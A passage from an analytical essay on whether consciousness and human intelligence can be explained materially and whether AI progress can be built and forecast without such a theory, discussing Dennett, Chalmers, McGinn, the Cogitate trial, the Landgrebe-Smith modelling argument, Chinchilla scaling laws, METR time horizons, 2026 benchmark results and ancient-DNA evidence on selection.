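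Dennett also used an illusion in which a red spot flashes and then a green spot flashes nearby. People report a single spot that moves across and changes colour halfway. The brain cannot add the green midway until the second flash has arrived. Perhaps it delays the experience and edits it first, or perhaps people experience two separate spots and the brain immediately rewrites their memory. Dennett pointed out that both explanations fit everything people could report, even to themselves. He concluded that there is no exact moment at which something becomes conscious, only many processes that keep revising the brain's version of events.

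Critics of illusionism object that an illusion is itself an experience. A person who sees a mirage is wrong about the water, but she still sees something. Illusionists reply that by "seeming" they mean only that the brain makes a mistaken judgement, which a machine could also make.

The zombie argument unexpectedly supports them. A zombie would say it is conscious and write about the hard problem. Its brain is physically the same as a person's, so whatever causes these claims in the zombie also causes them in the person. Experience then seems to have nothing to do with why people talk about experience. Chalmers accepts that this is a serious difficulty for his view. It shows that intuition is a poor guide here, because a being with no experience would report the same intuition. It does not prove that nobody feels pain, and many people are more certain that pain exists than they are of any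 theory that denies it.

### Arguments for something beyond matter

Thomas Nagel connects the hard problem with evolution in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012). If physics cannot explain experience, he argues, then an evolutionary theory based only on physics cannot explain why conscious animals appeared. He also argues that because selection favours whatever helps animals survive, it is unclear why it produced minds that can reason their way to truths about logic or distant stars. He suggests that nature may contain laws that make the appearance of minds likely, but he is an atheist and does not propose a designer.

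Pinker's account of how people reuse practical ideas for abstract subjects weakens Nagel's argument about reason, though Nagel could reply that anyone who relies on that account is already trusting reason. Nagel's argument about consciousness depends on whether the hard problem is real. His own proposal is underdeveloped, since he does not say what its laws are, how fast they work, or what evidence would count against them.

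In *The Immortal Mind* (2025), the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor and the journalist Denyse O'Leary argue that people have souls, partly on evidence from brain surgery. In the mid-twentieth century, Wilder Penfield stimulated the brains of patients who were awake during epilepsy operations. The stimulation made them move, feel tingling or remember scenes, but it did not make them reason, and Egnor adds that seizures don't make people do calculus either.

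This is weak evidence that reasoning happens outside the brain. Doing a sum takes the coordinated activity of many brain cells, and a crude electric pulse is more likely to disrupt that activity than to start it. Surgeons have found places where stimulation makes patients get sums wrong, as we would expect if the brain does the arithmetic.

Egnor and O'Leary also discuss patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. They usually still feel like one person, and Egnor and O'Leary take this as a sign of an undivided soul. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two such patients, who could report an object anywhere in view but could not say whether an object on the left matched one on the right. If an undivided soul did the seeing, it should have been able to compare the two objects.

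Their other evidence includes reports from people who came close to death and remembered watching their own resuscitation from above. Sam Parnia's research teams placed pictures in hospital wards where they were visible only from near the ceiling. As of a 2023 report, no survivor had identified one.

In *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, Smith, Smith and Stocks argue against a broader view they call mechanism, which includes the claims that everything is physical, that higher-level facts reduce to physics, that thinking is computation, and that earlier events determine later ones. They conclude that consciousness is its own kind of thing and does not need a reductive explanation.

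An objection to one of these claims need not affect the others. For example, Smith and colleagues note that a computer in Turing's sense has only countably many possible states, while the usual equations of physics describe quantities that vary continuously. At most, this shows that nature is not a digital computer. Searle denied that running a program produces a mind, but still thought that brains cause minds by ordinary biology. Smith and colleagues also cite tests from 2025 in which AI models failed at puzzles. Those results are out of date and are not evidence about what experience is.

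### Do these views explain more?

A theory that treats consciousness as fundamental can be a good explanation if it also states the laws that consciousness obeys. Nineteenth-century physicists could not explain electric charge by mechanics, so they accepted it as a basic feature of nature and found its laws. Chalmers wants to treat experience the same way, but he has only outlines of the laws. For now, he has to accept without explanation that certain brain states come with pain, just as materialists have to accept that those states are pain. Neither side has explained more of the hard problem, and the materialist view is simpler.

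Materialists have explained far more than believers in souls about everything else in the mind. They can say why a stroke in one part of the brain takes away speech and a stroke in another takes away the ability to recognise faces. Some people blinded by damage to the visual cortex sincerely insist that they can see, so the damage seems to have also impaired their ability to notice it. This is a problem for the view that the soul uses the brain as a pianist uses a piano, and that a broken key spoils the music without harming the pianist, because an unharmed pianist could tell that the key was broken.

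### McGinn: a question people cannot answer

Colin McGinn agrees with materialists that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but he also agrees with their critics that no one has found it, and he thinks no one ever will. In a 1989 paper he argued that people can approach the problem only through introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection tells them about their experiences but not about the brain. When they study the brain, they find only objects in space, and any theory they invent to explain those objects will be about more objects in space. He concluded that people cannot discover the property that links the brain to experience, a limit he calls cognitive closure.

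McGinn, in *Limits of Intelligence*, uses bats as a smaller example, based on an argument of Nagel's. Bats find their way by echoes, and a biologist can learn everything about a bat's brain and still not know what this is like for the bat. Thinking harder would not help, because people can understand an experience only if they have had similar ones.

Dennett called arguments for closure pseudo-biological. According to these arguments, spiders cannot think about fishing, so human minds must have limits too. He replied that people, unlike spiders, share their ideas through language, so today's students understand things that the geniuses of earlier generations could not have thought of. People can also ask about consciousness, whereas a spider cannot even ask about fishing.

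These replies do not prove that the problem has a solution, because people may be able to ask questions that they cannot answer. McGinn's argument is weaker where it claims that observing objects can lead only to ideas about similar objects. Physicists arrived at curved space-time and quantum states by studying planets and hot metal, and neither idea resembles anything they could see. If McGinn is right, the stronger version of step 4 is true for consciousness, but because of the limits of human minds rather than because of materialism, so people who believe in souls could not explain consciousness either.

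### Chomsky: what does "material" mean?

Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, argues that the whole debate depends on a word, "material", that no longer has a clear meaning. It had one in the early seventeenth century, when the world was understood as a machine, like a clock, whose parts moved each other only by contact. Descartes accepted this for stones and animals, but thought no machine could use language as people do, saying new things that suit the situation but that the situation does not force them to say. He therefore proposed a second substance, mind.

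Then Isaac Newton showed that the Sun pulls on the Earth across empty space. He and his critics thought that action at a distance was absurd, but the theory worked. Chomsky says that Newton's physics got rid of the mechanical view of matter, whereas people usually say that it kept that view and got rid of the immaterial mind. Since then, "physical" has meant whatever physicists need to assume, so there has been no fixed idea of matter that the mind could conflict with. Darwin wrote in an early notebook that thought, as a product of the brain, need not be more wonderful than gravity.

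In 1927 Bertrand Russell noted that chemical laws could not yet be reduced to physical ones. The reduction was impossible with the physics of the time, and the two subjects were unified only after quantum theory had changed physics. Chemists had made great progress in the meantime by ignoring the gap. Chomsky thinks that linguists and psychologists should likewise ignore the gap between their subjects and brain science, and that brain science may eventually have to change.

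This is good advice for researchers and a fair warning to anyone who says that "matter" could never think. But dropping the word doesn't remove the hard problem, which is why any process that scientists describe by its structure and effects comes with experience, whether or not they call it material. Quantum theory still describes structures, though different ones from earlier physics. Chomsky thinks it a truism that human minds have limits, just as rats cannot learn a maze that depends on prime numbers. That is a reason to expect that humans can't answer some questions, but not a reason to think consciousness is one of them.

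### Testing two theories

Neuroscientists mostly set the hard problem aside and ask which brain activity accompanies experience. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the Cogitate trial, the largest direct test of rival answers. Supporters of the two theories agreed beforehand on what each predicted and what would count as failure, and neutral teams did the experiments.

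One theory was Dehaene and his colleagues' version of global workspace theory, which gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The other, integrated information theory, holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect each other as a whole that cannot be divided into independent pieces. Its supporters expect to find such a whole mainly at the back of the brain.

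The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for a few targets, such as one particular face, so the researchers could also study brain activity for pictures irrelevant to the task. The researchers scanned blood flow in 120 participants to see where activity occurred, and measured magnetic fields in 102 to see when it occurred. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

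| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex must | Mainly the back of the brain | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while a picture stays in view? | A burst of prefrontal activity when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it lasts | The first prefrontal burst occurred but not the second; some activity at the back lasted, but information about orientation did not |
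| Which areas work in step? | The prefrontal cortex and areas for faces or objects, briefly | Areas within the back of the brain, for as long as the picture lasts | The main measure supported neither; a second measure found brief prefrontal links and no lasting links at the back |

The lack of a second burst of prefrontal activity is the worst result for workspace theory. The theory predicts one burst when a picture appears and another when it disappears, because the person's experience changes both times. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in the main analysis showed both. Weak equipment probably doesn't explain this, because the same region responded strongly when pictures appeared, and visual areas responded when they disappeared.

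The absence of lasting links is the worst result for integrated information theory, but the evidence for this absence is thinner. Only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex for the same analysis.

Ferrante and colleagues did not declare a winner. They admit that the trial tested where each theory places consciousness in the brain more than its central idea, so a supporter of the workspace theory could place the workspace elsewhere and keep the theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* agrees that neither theory's central prediction held up fully, but argues that the more important lesson is about the measurements. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, describe plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

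Neuroscientists do not have an agreed theory of consciousness, which supports the weaker version of step 4. Materialist researchers said in advance what would prove them wrong and then published the results. Their failed predictions are not evidence for a soul, because no dualist theory made a prediction that the trial could have tested.

### Separating the two problems

The trial addressed only what Chandaria and colleagues call the mapping problem, the question of which kinds of organisation go with which experiences. Even complete success would have left the hard problem open, because it would have shown which activity goes with an experience but not why it does.

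On this account, most sides in the dispute about the hard problem ask a version of the same question. A materialist looks for the processes that experience consists of. A dualist like Chalmers looks for the physical arrangements that his proposed laws link to experience. An idealist, who thinks that reality is ultimately mental, still has to explain why a person has a rich inner life and a rock does not. An illusionist asks which brain mechanisms make people insist that they have experiences. All of them could use the results of the Cogitate trial.

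The approach needs one assumption, that experience depends on a system's organisation in a regular way that people can discover. It therefore excludes McGinn's view that the link exists but people cannot grasp it, and the view of some dualists that no laws connect mind and body. It also excludes Huxley's view that experience has no effects, since nothing a person said or did would then be evidence of it. Chandaria and colleagues say that if any of these views is true, nobody can work out whether an unfamiliar system is conscious, but they do not claim that the views are false.

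This division of work is sensible, but Chalmers may not belong where they put him. If physical causes explain everything a person says, as the zombie argument suggests, then reports of experience are no better evidence on his view than on Huxley's. Chalmers has to assume that people's reports are broadly right before he can start looking for laws. Materialists make the same assumption about other people, but on their view the experience can help cause the report.

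### Machines if materialism is false

Rejecting materialism is not in itself a reason to think that machines are limited. Chalmers, who rejects materialism, believes that experience depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. He imagines surgeons replacing someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the cells did, so that her behaviour never changes. If her experience faded during the process, she would at some point sincerely describe a bright red tomato while seeing only a dull pink one, although nothing had gone wrong with her reasoning. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he expects her to be fully conscious even when her whole brain is made of chips. He also takes superhuman AI seriously, for reasons that do not depend on whether machines feel anything.

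The argument from "the mind is not physical" to "machines cannot match people" needs two more premises, that the non-physical part of the mind does some of the thinking and that no machine could do that work in another way. Egnor asserts the first when he says that brains cannot produce abstract thought. Someone who argues from the possibility of zombies cannot easily assert it, because a zombie would solve every problem that its human twin solves without having any experience.

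## Can artificial intelligence be built, and its progress predicted, without a theory of intelligence?

According to step 5a, expectations of superhuman AI have no foundation without a theory of human intelligence. They could still have some foundation if engineers can build more capable machines without the theory, or if past progress follows regularities that forecasters can rely on. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (revised edition, 2025), by the AI company founder Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, makes the strongest case against building without a theory. They argue that engineers cannot build what they cannot model. Step 5a depends on the same premise, though their conclusion goes further.

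### No model, no machine

Landgrebe and Smith argue that a mathematical obstacle will prevent any AI from equaling or exceeding human intelligence in general.

(1) Human intelligence is the work of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.

(2) Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system.

(3) A computer can only run mathematical models, so engineers can give it human intelligence only if they have an adequate model of the system that produces that intelligence.

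(4) So nobody will build a computer with human-level general intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call this argument "a claim about the availability of models". Faster computers would not help. The argument does not depend on souls or the hard problem of consciousness, since both men are strict materialists, and none of its premises involves a theory of consciousness or of the origin of language.

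They use "complex" in a technical sense. A pendulum clock is not complex, because a few equations predict its behavior. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024) lists seven features that the book attributes to complex systems. Their parts come and go, and interact in different ways. Several physical forces act on them at once. They take in energy from outside, their boundaries shift, and small differences at the start can grow into large ones. They are also non-ergodic, meaning that an average over many cases can differ from what happens in a single case over time.

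Landgrebe and Smith explain the last feature with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large crowd grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what she started with, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with £100, after a hundred rounds a typical player has 52 pence, but a few very lucky players have nearly all the money, which raises the expected average to about £13,150.

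They think machine learning fails for a similar reason. A program that did well on its training data will do well later only if later situations resemble those in the data, and human life keeps producing situations that don't.

The gamble does not show this. A program could learn its rule from a few hundred tosses and then work out both the crowd's average and the typical player's loss, so being non-ergodic is not enough to make a system impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the example is much simpler than real complex systems, but they still need the further claim that real systems change in ways no program could learn. A program may also succeed without a guarantee, just as a doctor can usually treat her next patient without a guarantee that the patient will resemble any she has treated.

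Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they answer two opposing arguments. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that it would help only someone who already had the right equations and knew the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles. The other argument relies on a 1989 theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range. The theorem shows that suitable settings for the network exist, but not that training will find them. Both arguments therefore show at most that such a machine is possible in principle, which is a poor basis for a forecast.

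### Does a machine have to copy the brain?

Critics mostly reject premise 3. Jonathan Simon accepts for the sake of argument that nobody can model a particular brain well enough to predict its choices. Nobody can predict exactly which houses a hurricane will hit either, but a computer can simulate a realistic hurricane. He compares AI to the drum machines of the 1980s, which people used to make music even though they could not reproduce every small variation in a human drummer's timing. Similarly, a machine might have human-level intelligence without matching any particular person.

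The computer scientist Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, adds that most AI researchers are trying to find out how much of thinking a computer can do, not to recreate a brain. A self-driving car needs only a better safety record than human drivers, not a mathematical proof that it will never crash. Rapaport also objects to premise 2, because Landgrebe and Smith often write that no *known* mathematics can model complex systems, which leaves open the possibility that mathematicians may later discover some that can.

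Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand a perfect copy. They think even an approximate model would fall short of what people do in an open-ended world. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare what machines achieve to a weather forecast, which imitates the weather only in part. But people don't master complex systems either. As Simon points out, someone who cannot know next month's weather packs both an umbrella and suntan lotion. A computer can follow such rules of thumb too.

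The dispute depends largely on what counts as having a model. If having a model means having equations that somebody understands, premise 3 is false, because language models converse in English and nobody has equations for English conversation. Engineers choose a network and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts text well. Landgrebe and Smith themselves call the results "huge implicit models". If a trained network counts as a model, premise 3 may be true, but premise 2 becomes a claim about how far training can go. People have to train and test networks to settle that claim, since mathematicians cannot settle it by listing the equations they lack.

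*What Is a Machine?* objects that the modelling argument also assumes AI will be what it is today, a program trained on data and run on a digital computer, when other kinds are conceivable. Deery (2020), in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, argues that AI faces a different obstacle because engineers have no substitute for the way evolution shapes an animal's intelligence around its survival. Neither point changes the main weakness of the modelling argument. As Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) notes, people routinely build complex systems they do not understand. The reviewer suggests that the book may therefore be a better argument that nobody can guarantee the safety of AI than that nobody can build it.

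### Engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the first general theory of such engines until 1824. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) use steam engines and aeroplanes as examples of technology that came before its theory. They think AI is in the same position, because engineers still train neural networks by methods found largely through trial and error.

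These cases show that builders do not always need a theory, but they are a biased sample because people remember the machines that worked. Inventors also spent centuries on perpetual motion machines without a theory of energy, and the theory later explained why they had all failed. In 1700, nobody could have predicted which inventors would succeed just from their lack of a theory.

Mine owners could also measure how much water a Newcomen engine raised for each bushel of coal, so they could tell whether a new design was better. AI developers have no measure of general intelligence that everyone accepts, and they may raise a test score without improving what the test is supposed to measure.

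The aeroplane is a closer parallel, since birds had already shown that flight was possible and engineers achieved it without feathers or flapping wings. In 1901 the Wright brothers tested about two hundred small wings in a home-made wind tunnel, because they had found that the published figures for lift were unreliable. This let them measure the lift of a wing without being able to derive it from the laws of physics. Measurement can replace theory for some purposes, but it is less useful for problems nobody has thought to measure. Steam boilers kept exploding through much of the nineteenth century, partly because builders learned about their weaknesses from accidents.

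AI researchers can measure far more than the Wright brothers could. Simon and colleagues note that researchers can inspect every number in a network at any moment of its training, so the difficulty is the network's complexity. This is still a serious difficulty, because someone can know every step of a process without knowing what the process does. The New Atlantis describes a person who follows a long list of instructions such as "decide if these two numbers are equal" and may carry them all out correctly without ever finding out that he has been sorting books.

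Simon and colleagues expect a theory that would predict overall features of training, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They already have exact solutions for some simplified networks, and methods for carrying settings over from small networks to large ones. Such a theory would make AI easier to predict, but it would describe how networks learn. Their plan doesn't require first explaining consciousness or the origin of language.

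### The scaling formula

For now, developers predict the results of training mainly from regularities in earlier results. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, the largest with just over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better.
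- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody's next word is completely predictable.
- A and α describe the loss due to the model's limited size. A sets how large this part is, and α how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
- B and β do the same for the limited amount of text.

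The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

This loss equals the uncertainty of a choice among about seven equally likely tokens, since e^1.94 is about 7. With ten times as many parameters and the same training text, the loss would be about 1.89. Each further improvement takes more resources than the last, but the rate of improvement is predictable, and the calculation uses no facts about brains or grammar.

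The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data on about 240 of the models from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. The formula did not fit these data well with those constants. Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants too much, and its software had stopped searching for the best fit too early. The team had also reported a margin of error so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

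| | E | A | α | B | β | Loss for Chinchilla's size and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2085.4 | 0.37 | 1.97 |

(The table rounds the corrected constants, but its last column uses more precise values.) The two versions give nearly the same loss for a model of Chinchilla's size. In the original version, a larger model could lower that loss by about 0.25 before reaching the floor, E, but in the corrected version it could lower it by only about 0.16.

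DeepMind's practical advice still holds after the correction. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the corrected formula also gives about 20, whereas the published constants gave about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the advice robust.

The formula is now mostly of historical interest as a guide to AI progress. Developers often train smaller models on far more text than the formula's optimum, because small models are cheaper to run. In 2024, Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. Developers also train models further on problems with checkable answers and let them work for longer before answering, neither of which the formula covers. Even in 2022, it predicted loss and not ability, so nobody could infer from a fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.89 whether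 a model could now find a mistake in a contract.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure ability more directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it. METR times experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and gives the model the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results, which shows the model's chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and reads the horizon from that curve. The horizon does not measure how long the model works, and a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

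OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though it noted that progress might have accelerated in 2024. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, the best models would have reached 16 hours about 22 months after o3, early in 2027. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon to be at least 16 hours. Forecasts based on the longer trend would have correctly predicted continued rapid growth but dated the 16-hour horizon most of a year too late.

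METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A horizon depends on where a model starts to fail, and a very capable model completes nearly all the tasks METR has, leaving too few failures to estimate its horizon reliably.

Any errors in METR's estimates of how long experts need for each task make this worse, because they make success seem to depend less on task length than it does. The fitted curve is then too flat, and for the best models it reaches 50 per cent at too long a task length. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might reduce these models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 per cent.

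Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. In a separate note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A trend in software tasks is therefore weak evidence about when machines will exceed people in nearly all fields.

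### Where AI stood in October 2026

Landgrebe and Smith think that test scores are poor evidence of intelligence in any case. They cite OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including checks that rejected correct answers. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions, presumably because the solutions were in their training data. Bad checks lower a score and memorised solutions raise it, so both are reasons to distrust it.

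They concede that a flawed test does not show that the ability is missing. They also predict that if testers keep using material that was not in the training data, machines will fail because they can't handle what they have not seen. Some recent results are relevant to that prediction.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from a foundation that François Chollet co-founded, follows his idea of measuring how well a system learns something new. The player enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games, and the foundation keeps the ones it uses for official scores off the public internet. When the test was released in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent or less. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent in September with the standard software that the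 foundation uses to compare models. It scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that managed the model's memory in a way OpenAI had designed. The foundation does not claim that the model has general intelligence, and companies may have trained their models on similar games. But a rise from almost nothing to 62.7 per cent in six months is hard to reconcile with the prediction.

Progress in mathematics was equally fast. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the original 50 research-level problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test that the institute Epoch AI maintains. Epoch later found and corrected many errors in FrontierMath, leaving 43 problems in this tier. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The corrections are far too small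 to explain the gap between the two scores.

Epoch already knew the answers to these problems. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of new mathematics by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For those, readers mainly need to check that the formal statement matches the result stated in the manuscript. The others are unverified, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors. A correct proof of a new result is strong evidence against the idea that models only repeat their training data.

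Models have done less well where nobody can check the answer mechanically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the model was older than GPT-6 Astra. The result still fits how developers train models, since a correct proof is much easier to reward than a good choice of what to investigate.

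### How far a trend reaches

Even a formula that fits its data well may be of little use far beyond them. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) fitted a Chinchilla-type formula to published results from each of four series of language models, then looked for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the computing used to train the largest model in each series, the predictions of how much computing a given loss would require differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of the difference arose because the usual method had not found the best fit. But on artificial data, two curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

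So 5a is partly right. Developers can build capable systems and predict some of their improvements without a theory of human intelligence, so expectations for the next year or so in software or mathematics have a basis. Like most technology forecasts, they depend on companies continuing to spend money and find useful training methods. There is much less support for expecting AI to exceed people in nearly all fields by a certain date, because that extends trends from a few kinds of task to all the others, and to levels nobody has measured. A better theory of how networks learn might improve that forecast, but it is not obvious that a theory of consciousness would.

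Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years, without knowing anything about gravity. The method worked for centuries. But eclipses separated by this interval form a series, and each series ends after more than twelve hundred years, when the Moon no longer passes through the Earth's shadow on the expected date. Nobody could have worked that out from the cycle alone, and likewise nobody can tell from a trend in AI progress alone when it will end.

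## Would a theory of human intelligence set an upper limit for artificial intelligence?

According to step 5b, a theory of human intelligence would show how far AI can advance, just as understanding the Moon's motion lets astronomers work out when a series of eclipses will end. The Babylonians could not do this from their cycle alone. Nobody has such a theory of intelligence, but several people have proposed limits that it might include. A limit supports step 5b only if it is real and applies to machines as well as to animals or people.

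### Miles's two ceilings

Miles comes closest to step 5b, because he derives an upper limit for artificial intelligence from an account of how language made humans intelligent. His argument is roughly as follows.

(1) Cleverer mammals are better at cheating each other, and cheating breaks up large groups. Chimpanzees and bonobos rarely live in groups of more than a hundred.

(2) Advanced thought needs large groups, because it depends on a division of labour and on learning from earlier generations.

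(3) So animal intelligence normally stays low. This is the first ceiling.

(4) Human ancestors broke through it when their brains could handle language and shared ideas. Culture, instead of kinship, then held their groups together.

(5) Once culture had replaced natural groups, natural selection had nothing left to act on and stopped favouring intelligence. This is the second ceiling.

(6) So natural selection cannot produce anything smarter than humans, anywhere in the universe.

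Miles concludes that aliens might have far better technology than ours but would be no cleverer. He does not explain what raised our ancestors' brains to the level in (4) if group life was holding intelligence down.

He says the argument is implicit in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), which he credits to the biologist John Maynard Smith, though Maynard Smith wrote it with Eörs Szathmáry. The book describes eight changes in how living things store information and pass it on, including the origin of sex and of insect colonies. The last is the change from primate societies to human societies with language. Language is on the list because, like DNA, it can carry an unlimited number of messages with a limited set of units.

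That claim is about societies and inheritance, but Miles restates it as a claim about high intelligence and infers the ceilings himself. A list of past transitions cannot show that there will never be another. In a shorter book in 1999, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry asked whether electronic devices might one day reproduce and replace the living things that made them, and answered that they did not know.

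Four readers replied to Miles in the *Letters* section of Philosophy Now's next issue. Paul Buckingham and Heather Waite both disputed (5), arguing that even in a large society, some people have more surviving children than others, and selection can favour intelligence if clever people find partners more easily or provide better for their families. Buckingham added that average IQ scores rose by at least thirty points in a century, and that people differ widely in intelligence.

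The objection to (5) is correct in principle. Culture changes which differences between people matter, but it does not stop them from mattering. Dairy farming, for example, led to selection for adults who could digest milk. The rise in IQ scores is less relevant, because it was much too fast to be genetic and probably came from schooling, health and other changes in how people live. The variation between people supports Buckingham more, since selection requires inherited differences.

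Thomas Jeffries questioned whether humans are unusually peaceful by nature, an idea Miles uses to show how far humans have advanced beyond other apes. Jeffries cited figures for eight peoples in New Guinea and the Amazon, among whom war caused between 15 and 55 per cent of male deaths, compared with about 1 per cent in Europe and the United States in the twentieth century. Anthropologists dispute such figures. But if the figures are even roughly right, language and a complex brain were not enough to make people peaceful, and courts and police deserve some of the credit.

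### What ancient DNA shows

Geneticists can now test whether selection stopped. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They tested whether each of 9.7 million genetic variants had become steadily more or less common, beyond what migration and chance would explain. They found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome. One variant that raises the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost zero to about 20 per cent of gene copies in 4,000 years, presumably because it protected people against some infection.

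Most differences in intelligence-test scores are associated with very many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Geneticists add these effects into a polygenic score, which predicts part of the difference between people today. Akbari and colleagues found that the average polygenic score for test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years (margin of error about 0.12). Most of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago. By then, many people lived in towns, and language was, by most estimates, at least 100,000 years old.

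The rise of 0.74 standard deviations is in the polygenic score, not in intelligence itself. If the score accounts for a tenth of the variation in test results, its correlation with them is √0.1, or about 0.316. The expected rise in test results is then 0.74 × 0.316 ≈ 0.23 standard deviations, or about three and a half IQ points. Genetic variants missing from the score could have added to this rise or cancelled it.

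Akbari and colleagues give further reasons for caution. There are no intelligence test results from the Bronze Age, and a variant associated with good results in a modern school may have had a quite different effect on a farmer then. Many of the same variants are also associated with a lower risk of diabetes, so selection may have acted on how people stored fat. They found no sign of selection on the variants linked to brain volume. In Iceland over the last century, selection went in the opposite direction, against variants associated with more years of schooling. The study also covers only one part of the world.

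Other studies support the general finding more than the part about test scores. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, studied 7,244 people from five regions, including Africa and the Americas, and found 31 clear signals of selection. The number is much smaller because the sample was smaller and the methods were different. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also reports a rise in a score for general cognition among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, though many of them are probably in the larger study too. In the same people, a score based on DNA regions that the researchers link to language hardly changed.

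So nobody has shown that people became more intelligent after they had culture. But contrary to (5), selection still had something to act on. "Natural selection is everywhere," Akbari's colleague David Reich said on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

### Compassion instead of a ceiling

Even a sound version of Miles's argument would not support step 5b. He writes that humans are the smartest beings the universe can get to "naturally", but developers can decide to improve intelligence whether or not natural selection favours it.

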